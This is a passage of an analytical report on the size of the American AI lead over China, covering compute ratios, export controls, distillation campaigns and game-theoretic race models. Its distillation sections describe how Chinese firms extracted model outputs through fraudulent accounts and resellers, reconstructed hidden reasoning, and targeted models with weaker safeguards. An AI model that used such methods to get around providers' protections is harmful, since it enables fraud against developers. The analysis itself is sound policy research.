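The last column of the table converts each ratio into months at *G* = 13, before any distillation.

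| Source | American advantage | What it compares | Worth in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | 3.5 times | One leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart | 6 |
| RAND | 6.4 times | Whole countries, May 2025 | 9 |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 times | Whole countries, November 2026 | 9 |
| Parrack | 9 times | Whole countries, October 2026 | 10 |
| Fist and colleagues | 10 times | Compute each country can use, August 2026 | 11 |
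| Anthropic | 11 times | Whole countries, with tighter controls | 11 |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | 16 times | Leading developers, including rented chips | 13 |
| Fist and colleagues | 50–100 times | Compute that each side produces | 18–22 |

Parrack's estimate of 3.5 and IFP's estimate of 16 for America's compute advantage could both be right. A 16-fold advantage between the countries would shrink to about 3.5-fold between their leading companies if four or five companies split America's compute roughly evenly and one company held most of China's.

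The disagreement matters less than the range suggests, because the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Each doubling adds just over three months, so a ratio of 16 gives a lead only four months longer than a ratio of seven. This also makes a lead hard to extend, since adding six months requires multiplying the ratio by 3.6.

Distillation increases the compute advantage the United States would need for a twelve-month lead. Without fast-following, a thirteenfold advantage is enough. If distillation always lets China recover 6.5 months, the United States would need an advantage of about 50 times, and if it always lets China recover half the lead, about 170 times. These figures are probably too high, because distillation itself takes compute. Fist and colleagues point out that a small model learns less from a large teacher than a bigger model would, so China would also gain less from distillation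 if it had fewer chips.

### What keeps the compute gap open

China makes few advanced AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison leaves out other American chip designers, such as Google and Amazon. China's factories lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

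Money also constrains Chinese developers, who would struggle to buy as many chips as their American competitors even without export controls. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

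The controls cover both finished chips and the equipment for making them. Fist and colleagues credit the equipment controls with a 50–100-fold American advantage in the computing power each side produces. The advantage in the computing power each side can use is only tenfold, because China gets chips from elsewhere. These figures imply that foreign-made chips supply most of the compute China uses, perhaps 80–90%, if one ignores other countries and chips from earlier years.

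The chips reach Chinese companies in four ways, according to Fist and colleagues. The US government has approved some sales, including sales of Nvidia's powerful H200. Smugglers bring in other chips. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea may make chips for front companies in third countries, which breaks rules that Washington is not enforcing. Chinese companies can also legally rent American chips in data centres abroad.

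Smuggling can happen on a very large scale. Anthropic mentions a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. But renting chips may matter more for frontier models, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. The White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

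The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. In late November, Ahmed reported that Washington was tightening the rules on Asian data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The effect on the lead depends on what share of their compute Chinese developers rent. If they rent half, losing that half would raise IFP's ratio from 16 to 32 and add about three months to the lead. The lead would take time to grow, since Chinese developers would still have the models they had already trained.

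Fist and colleagues think that closing the gaps in both sets of controls could raise the usable advantage to well over 100 times and add "several months" to the lead. In the best case, with distillation also blocked, they estimate an American lead of over two years. The arithmetic supports that estimate, since going from ten to 100 times adds almost 11 months at *G* = 13, and 8 + 11 + 7 makes 26 months. But a lead that long requires every policy to succeed, and an 11-month gain is rather more than "several months" suggests.

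Licensed H200 sales to China probably shrink the US lead, on balance, over the next two or three years. Each chip sold adds to China's compute now, while any damage to Huawei would come later. The usual argument for selling is that it keeps China dependent on American chips and slows its own industry. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed this argument and called the impact of getting such chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic and IFP both want tighter controls, though, so they are likely to emphasise such evidence.

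### Why the gap might close

The best evidence against a lasting US compute advantage is Huawei's progress. CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. It also reports that a state-backed company has started producing advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which are an older type.

This is consistent with the forecast that Huawei will make 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, because half of China's demand could still be a very small share of the world's supply. Supplying half its own demand would make China much harder to constrain, since export controls on finished chips would affect only the other half. Wang is more sceptical, and thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

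The controls may help Huawei. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy worse ones at home, so the controls give Huawei customers that it would otherwise have had to win. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. That is a fair point about Beijing's intentions, but it is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies would have bought the resulting chips. According to Wang, Beijing is now also pushing these companies toward domestic chips by limiting their use of Nvidia's. This policy leaves Chinese developers with less compute today in the hope of independence later, so it adds to the American lead for the next few years.

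China's strongest advantage is electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States has added about 200. Qian warns against mistaking resources for useful capabilities, and this applies to electricity, which cannot train a model without chips. But a shortage of electricity may limit the American side. Fist and colleagues cite forecasts that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024, and a government review which found that new transmission projects take about ten years. If American companies cannot power the chips they buy, the ratio will stop growing even if the controls work perfectly.

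A national chip shortage also does not prevent one big training run. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect an entire ecosystem more than any individual model, just as a country with fewer production lines can still make a good product. China could even pool its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* described a hypothetical national project with 10% of the world's advanced compute, when Google had about 15%, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. On those older shares, the pooled project would have roughly matched or exceeded OpenAI's compute, and Google's extra compute would have given it a lead of about two months.

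Parrack uses newer figures and is less worried. He thinks that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American developer could match that with a small fraction of its own. Pooling would also be a major sacrifice for China, because companies would have to give up chips they use to serve customers. But it is the quickest way for a government to shrink a lead that rests on compute, because it requires no new factories and no American permission.

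### When AI builds AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the classic argument about speed by comparing the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the gap between the first project and the second. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever get far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

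A faster takeoff makes a given lag more decisive, but it doesn't necessarily make the lag longer. Suppose AI triples the speed of research at any developer whose models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level seven months after the leader. In those seven months, the leader makes 21 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and covers the same ground in seven months, so it is still seven months behind.

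The lead in time grows only if the follower's research speeds up less than the leader's. If the follower's research runs only 1.5 times as fast as before, it needs 14 months to catch up on work that would have taken it 21 months at its old pace. The lead then doubles from 7 months to 14.

Compute is the factor most likely to widen the lead to a year. Anthropic argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this effect will grow stronger as AI models do more of the research. A compute advantage would then "compound" into an algorithmic one. ChinaTalk is unconvinced by the opposite theory, that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. It cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that there is little reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster.

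Extra compute brings diminishing returns, however, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly a square-root relationship, in which nine times the compute would triple the speed.

Even at 1.9 times, two developers that started level would be a year apart after about 13 months if the slower one learned nothing from the faster one. The United States has had several times China's compute for years, but its lead has not grown this way. The lag that Epoch AI measured was widest in 2024. Either fast-following cancelled out the compounding, or AI was not yet doing enough of the research for compounding to matter. Anthropic's prediction could still prove right.

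The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to develop their next models, and pointed to the large gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In one safety-research project that Fist and colleagues describe, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. It is much less clear whether such results speed up progress as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarks show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

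A September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham found that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A loop sustains itself when each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large, without extra chips or people. Below that point the loop still amplifies progress. If every gain led to a further gain half as large, the total would be

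1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

The loop would then double the progress that extra chips and researchers produced, but progress would stop if no more were added. A developer with more chips would still gain more in absolute terms. But no developer could stop buying chips and rely on the loop to stay ahead, and the strongest versions of the compounding argument depend on that being possible.

A loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as models take over more of the work, or it could stay weak. Fist and colleagues note that even full automation might only continue the present trend, because compute could run short or good ideas could get harder to find. They add that data could also be lacking, and that skills learned in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work.

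### One developer or a whole country

Compute could give the United States a clear lead, but it is very unlikely to give one to a single American company. Export controls don't keep chips from domestic competitors, and a company would need about 13 times its nearest competitor's compute to lead by a year. By the AI Futures Project's older figures, Google had between 1.5 and three times as much compute as OpenAI, which would give it a lead of two to five months. Ideas also spread more easily between companies in the same city, and ChinaTalk mentions San Francisco house parties as one way this happens.

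Recursive self-improvement is a more plausible route for one developer, because a company can keep its best model to itself and use it for research. Fist and colleagues worry that a widening gap between a company's internal models and those available to everyone else would concentrate a great deal of power. In September 2026, the front-runner was about seven weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor. If AI tripled the front-runner's research speed during those weeks, the company would make about five months' worth of ordinary progress. It would need to go more than seven times as fast to make a year's worth.

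The front-runner's competitor would get the same boost seven weeks later, unless it had fewer chips or worse models for research. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, a seven-week lead might still be enough to decide the race. In a two-year takeoff, the competitor would have the boost for almost the whole period, so the front-runner would need some other advantage to get a year ahead.

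## How do followers close the gap?

The American advantage in compute should put the US about a year ahead, but China is closer than that. Part of the difference probably comes from fast-following, which means using what the leader has already found to progress with fewer resources. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can hold the same speed with much less effort.

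### Why it is cheaper to be second

The leader has to pay for experiments that fail. Suppose a developer has five ideas for improving a model, each costs $10 million to test, and only one works. On average it will find that one on the third try, after spending $30 million. A follower that hears which idea worked spends only $10 million. The follower may not need the leader's code, since a blog post about a promising technique can be enough.

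People who change jobs spread much more know-how than a blog post does. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements protect specific information, but not the general know-how that a researcher takes to the next employer. He also cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. But many of those researchers work in the United States, so the figure is weak evidence that know-how flows to China. Job moves probably do more to close the gaps between neighbouring American companies than the gap between the United States and China.

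A follower can also buy training materials that vendors first sold to frontier developers. Developers train models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version has to pass. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets. According to ChinaTalk, vendors often sell the same ones more widely and far more cheaply months later. If a developer waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price, it gets the same training results as an otherwise identical developer that bought early, and it can spend the savings on something else. This practice requires no fraud or espionage, and it would continue even if all distillation campaigns stopped.

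Open-weight models also spread techniques, because rivals can study them. Abiri reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. That share is a poor guide to who can reach the frontier, since the best American models are closed. Chinese open models mostly help other Chinese companies, but they also help American ones. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, notes that several techniques from Chinese developers have become central to the design of American models.

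Stealing the leader's model weights would close the gap fastest. A thief with enough chips to run the model would match the leader at once, possibly before the leader had released the model to the public. The incidents Abiri mentions were less serious. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and gave rise to many derivative models, and a breach at OpenAI the same year exposed details of its AI development. Stolen weights also go out of date, because the thief lacks the staff, data and experiments that will produce the next model, and so has to steal again or fall behind. A stolen training method might be more useful in the long run, because the thief can use it on its own later models.

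### Distillation by the million

Distillation is the best-documented channel. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. The periods covered vary greatly in length, so the last column of the table gives a daily average.

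| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure | September figure, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
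| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign seems to have sped up after Anthropic complained about it. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that Anthropic told two US senators in June that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million came in the following eight weeks, at more than two million a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may just have got better at spotting them.

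Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which run thousands of false accounts. Some resellers record their customers' conversations and sell the records as training data. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such records, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

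Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and that customers who thought they were using Kimi got Claude's replies. If this happened while someone was testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service, the test would have made China look closer to the US than it was. Evaluators who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid this problem.

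According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build training environments and study new model designs. A follower that can use the leader's models gets some of the same boost to its research, which complicates the theory that AI research will widen the lead by itself.

On 8 September 2026, the US government made its own accusation in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. They added that DeepSeek's $5.6 million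 training cost leaves out the data it obtained this way. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

The Next Web reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, in The Korea Times, reports Beijing's position that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States is making "unfounded accusations" in pursuit of a monopoly. Saying that distillation is common does not deny that these exchanges took place. The dispute is largely over whether the companies used fraud and other unauthorised access to get them. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, through account data that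 matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases through other companies' records. That would be fairly strong evidence, but most of it is in private logs that outsiders cannot check.

Even if the counts are right, they measure how much text Chinese companies collected, and it is harder to determine how much that text improved their models. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so Alibaba's last hundred million may have added much less than its first few million. Over one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had.

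The agencies' claim that distillation is "the core" also conflicts with *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, which argued that distillation is not the main source of Chinese progress. A White House memo from April, as reported by ASIS International, made the more modest claim that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. On that account, distillation brings a follower closer but also makes it look closer than it is.

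### How well the defences work

American developers now hide most of their models' reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model, and show a summary instead. They also look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, ban the accounts, and ask suspicious customers to prove who they are. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that such measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover the hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%.

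Even cuts this large would leave many exchanges because the campaigns were so big. If a 90% cut applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, almost as many as Anthropic counted for all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's February total.

Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards", and there is precedent. A House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies and resellers after American developers tightened their controls in response to DeepSeek, according to ASIS International. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. ChinaTalk reports that other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

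Distillers also move to whichever model is easiest to copy. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they thought those had weaker protections. A company that protects its own model well may therefore just send distillers to a competitor.

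Coding agents are even harder to protect. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, so hiding the reasoning hides nearly everything of value. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests, mostly on the customer's own computer, which must receive each command to carry it out. The developer therefore cannot hide these actions without breaking the product. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can record the sequence of actions and the finished code, run tests to see which attempts worked, and train on those.

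This may help explain why ChinaTalk considers agentic coding the area where China is closest to the United States. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure, focused on agentic coding. Alibaba's much larger campaign targeted software engineering too.

Keeping a model away from the public seems to work better than any of this. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

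### Old capabilities get cheaper

Followers would catch up with old models even without contact with the leader, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Abiri cites an estimate that a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70% a year. The cost of running models fell even faster, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. These figures are old and reflect cheaper chips and price competition as well as better algorithms.

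Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current performance after four halvings, or about 32 months, without buying more chips. It would get there sooner if it did buy more.

But the leader has had the same 32 months and the same four halvings, so its existing chips can now do what would once have taken sixteen times as many. By the time the follower reaches the leader's old position, the leader has advanced by just as much. Better algorithms narrow the gap only if the follower has some that the leader lacks, or if the leader gains less from them, perhaps because it is approaching a limit.

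Many uses of AI require only older capabilities. A criminal who needs last year's hacking ability, or a factory that needs last year's planning software, benefits as the cost of those capabilities falls, even if China never gets any closer to the frontier.

### Do leads evaporate?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks leads in AI do not last. He rejects the idea that a country should drop its safety rules to win the race. He argues that doing so makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

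Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead. In Chatbot Arena's voting, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The gaps narrowed while the United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure and almost twelve times its private investment in AI. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computation, the openness of AI research, the movement of staff, and Chinese companies' adaptation to export controls. He concludes that if an advantage lasts only months, a country that gives up safety for speed accepts permanent risks for temporary benefits.

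His evidence is weaker than it looks, because percentage gaps are a poor guide to how far behind followers are in time. His figures come from Stanford's AI Index, and the 2.7% in its 2026 edition also suggests that the gap had stopped closing by then, if that figure is comparable with his. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag stayed at four months or more throughout.

Abiri is right about individual models. The Korea Times reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world for intelligence in July 2026, and that newer models had pushed it down to ninth by September. American models lose their place in the same way. But a country can stay seven months ahead for years if its companies keep releasing new models, even though a rival matches each one within seven months.

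Much of Abiri's case against deregulation still holds. A persistent American lead is not evidence that weak safety rules produced it, and he accepts that deregulation might be a rational bargain if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

The lag has probably persisted because copying gets less useful as the follower gets closer. A company that relied entirely on distillation would have to wait for the leader to release a model, collect its answers, train on them and release the result. Some of this can happen quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the remaining steps take time, so distillation alone can shrink the lag a great deal but can't eliminate it.

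*America First* concludes that Chinese companies might be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead. It labels this speculation and calls for someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. The cycling analogy also gives some reason for doubt, because riders who save their strength behind someone else often win the final sprint. Chinese companies do original research, and they can improve a copied model with further training. Depending on American models makes it harder for them to overtake, but does not rule it out.

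### What it would take to reach a year

If Chinese companies moved at three-quarters of the American pace, their lag would grow by three months a year, so a lag of six to nine months would take one to two years to reach twelve. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the lag would take three to six months to reach twelve.

The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation is worth about 6.5 months to China. If so, the United States could extend a nine-month lead to a year by removing a little under half of that benefit, but extending a six-month lead to a year would require removing more than 90% of it. That would be hard, because the first few million exchanges are probably the most valuable, so a 90% cut in exchanges could leave much more than 10% of the benefit.

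American developers can do the most about distillation, but they would have to act together, because distillers go to whichever developer has the weakest protections. Identity checks put off legitimate customers, and much tighter limits on access would reduce the revenue that pays for the chips behind the American lead. The three US agencies suggested that developers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

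Developers could slow the trade in second-hand training data by paying vendors for exclusive rights, or the US government could restrict sales to China. Either would make the data more expensive for someone, and resellers might get around a ban, as they have with Claude. Better security against theft is mostly up to the companies, and it slows research because fewer of their staff can see and discuss important work.

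It would be much harder to restrict the movement of people without hurting the leader. If nearly half of the top researchers studied in China, the United States would lose some of its best staff, possibly to its competitors, by keeping them out of American companies. Washington also cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing their models and learning from one another.

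## What do formal models say leaders and followers will do?

The estimates of compute and copying so far take each side's effort as given. But developers and governments choose how fast to go and how much care to take, and those choices probably depend on the size of the lead. Game theorists study this by specifying what each side can do and what it wants, then looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where neither side would do better by changing only its own.

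Formal models predict different effects from a lead. In one, a large enough lead makes the leader perfectly careful, while in another, it can make the follower gamble recklessly.

### How a lead can pay for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the model that later writers on AI races usually start from. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

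A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader's safety then follows in three steps:

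1. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It can then expect about *s* − *D*.
3. The follower therefore prefers to stay behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*

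With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4. Full safety requires a gap at least as large as the enmity.

In this model, a lead and a race coexist, and the lead makes the race safer without any agreement. But a leader whose capability gap over the follower is smaller than the enmity has to give up its whole lead for safety. If the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's level of precaution is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Subtracting precaution from capability gives the leader 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the follower 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the race ends in a near tie. Only a leader with a gap larger than the enmity can take full precautions and still finish ahead.

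The gap can also be converted into months. Dropping all precautions is worth one point in this model, so *D* is the lead divided by the time full precautions would take. The table shows the leader's safety if full precautions would take one or two years.

| Lead | One year, *e* = 1 | One year, *e* = 0.5 | Two years, *e* = 1 | Two years, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
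| 7 months | 0.58 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If full precautions took only six months, as in Bostrom's example, the present American lead of six to nine months would already leave enough time for them at any level of enmity. If they took two years, bitter enemies would still face a 50% chance of disaster even if one had a clear lead.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model makes disaster certain for a team that takes no precautions, which is probably too pessimistic. The teams also cannot improve their capabilities during the race, so the follower can catch up only by taking more risk.

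### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when chance sets each team's capability. With two teams, capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, including its own. The risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both.

When enmity is higher, openness can be riskier than secrecy. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

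In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) explain why information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. They also found that public information is usually less risky than private information, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* is an extreme case of this, because the team with the highest score always wins.

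Evidence about the size of a lead should therefore make a race less intense if the lead is clear and more intense if it is narrow. The same test results could show Washington that it has time to be careful and show an American company that a competitor is seven weeks behind.

### When a follower gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let both sides learn as the race goes on, so the follower can catch up. Each side chooses between deploying the technology now and waiting to understand it better. Knowledge has three levels. At the lower two, a side can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, a side has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

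A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by *e*, which is less than 1. Both sides would therefore rather lose than have a disaster, but they may still risk a disaster to avoid losing. For example, suppose the follower is certain to lose if it waits, and deploying now has a probability *q* of ending the race, including a probability *d* of ending it in disaster. If deploying doesn't end the race, the follower loses anyway.

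- Waiting costs *e*.
- Deploying costs *d* + (1 − *q*)*e* on average.

The follower gambles if *d* is less than *q* × *e*. In one of the paper's examples, the follower's best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster (*d*). The follower then gambles if enmity (*e*) is above 0.22 when *q* is 50%, or above 0.73 when *q* is 15%.

In the full model, the follower might catch up by waiting, which makes waiting more attractive. But Stafford and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the outcome still depends on *q* × *e*. When this product is high, the follower gambles. The race then becomes safer if the follower catches up, because it can get the same performance at much lower risk (1% in the example). When the product is moderate, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up. When it is very low, neither side deploys anything risky.

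In this model, a lead is therefore most dangerous when the follower has little hope of winning if it is careful but a fair chance if it is reckless. The leader may also take more risks to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. A follower too far behind to win by any means does nothing.

A one-year lead could either discourage the trailing country from gambling or encourage it. If a decisive advantage requires the very best model, a country with last year's model has almost no chance of winning and no reason to gamble. Gambling is much more tempting if last year's model is good enough to cripple an enemy's computer networks.

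Small improvements in safety can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Just above that level, the follower may hold back. Reducing the chance from 18% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk of a disaster.

The model cannot show how many months of lead would be enough, because it allows only one size of gap until one side masters the technology. Both sides also learn at the same rate however much they spend, so the leader cannot speed up in response to a threat.

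### Does the follower give up?

In the 1980s, economists studied the similar problem of how firms compete for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead can end a race.

In a hypothetical patent race, the leader needs five more steps to get the patent and the follower needs six. Each firm can take one step a month cheaply or three at great expense, and each immediately sees what the other does. If the follower sprints, the leader sprints too and still finishes first. The follower would pay for research and win nothing, so it drops out at once. The leader can then go back to the cheap pace.

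This result depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog the leader, meaning jump ahead before the leader can respond. If the leader learns about the sprint a month late, the follower will have three steps left and the leader four. That gives the follower a reason to stay in the race and the leader a reason to hurry even when it sees no threat. The follower can also leapfrog if research is so unpredictable that one lucky discovery can put it in front.

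*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which effort makes the next step more likely but never guarantees it, so the follower always has some chance of winning. In these models, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close. The leader has more to gain from its next step, which brings it closer to winning against a discouraged rival. The follower's next step only returns it to a close contest, where both must work hard. As the gap grows, the follower eases off, so the leader can too.

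If AI development works like this, a clear lead would tend to grow because the leader puts in more effort, and the race would become less intense as the gap widened. Stafford and colleagues' frustrated follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed* behaves in almost the opposite way, mainly because it can cut corners, and everyone shares the harm if that goes wrong. Harris and Vickers's follower can only try harder, which is expensive and probably futile.

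There is little evidence of which is closer to how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

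The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was higher, and that players' attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices after both players had played safely. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

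Players most reliably chose the unsafe move when their opponent had just done so. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment is a poor test of how people would respond to the risk of a shared disaster.

### A leader that pauses alone

Newer models emphasize the shared disaster more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing, which is perfectly safe. *C* is the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a *C* of 2 means a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

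The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and the countries know fairly well what it takes to win. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's capability, so a follower that races while the leader pauses can't quite close a gap of 0.2.

| Gap | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
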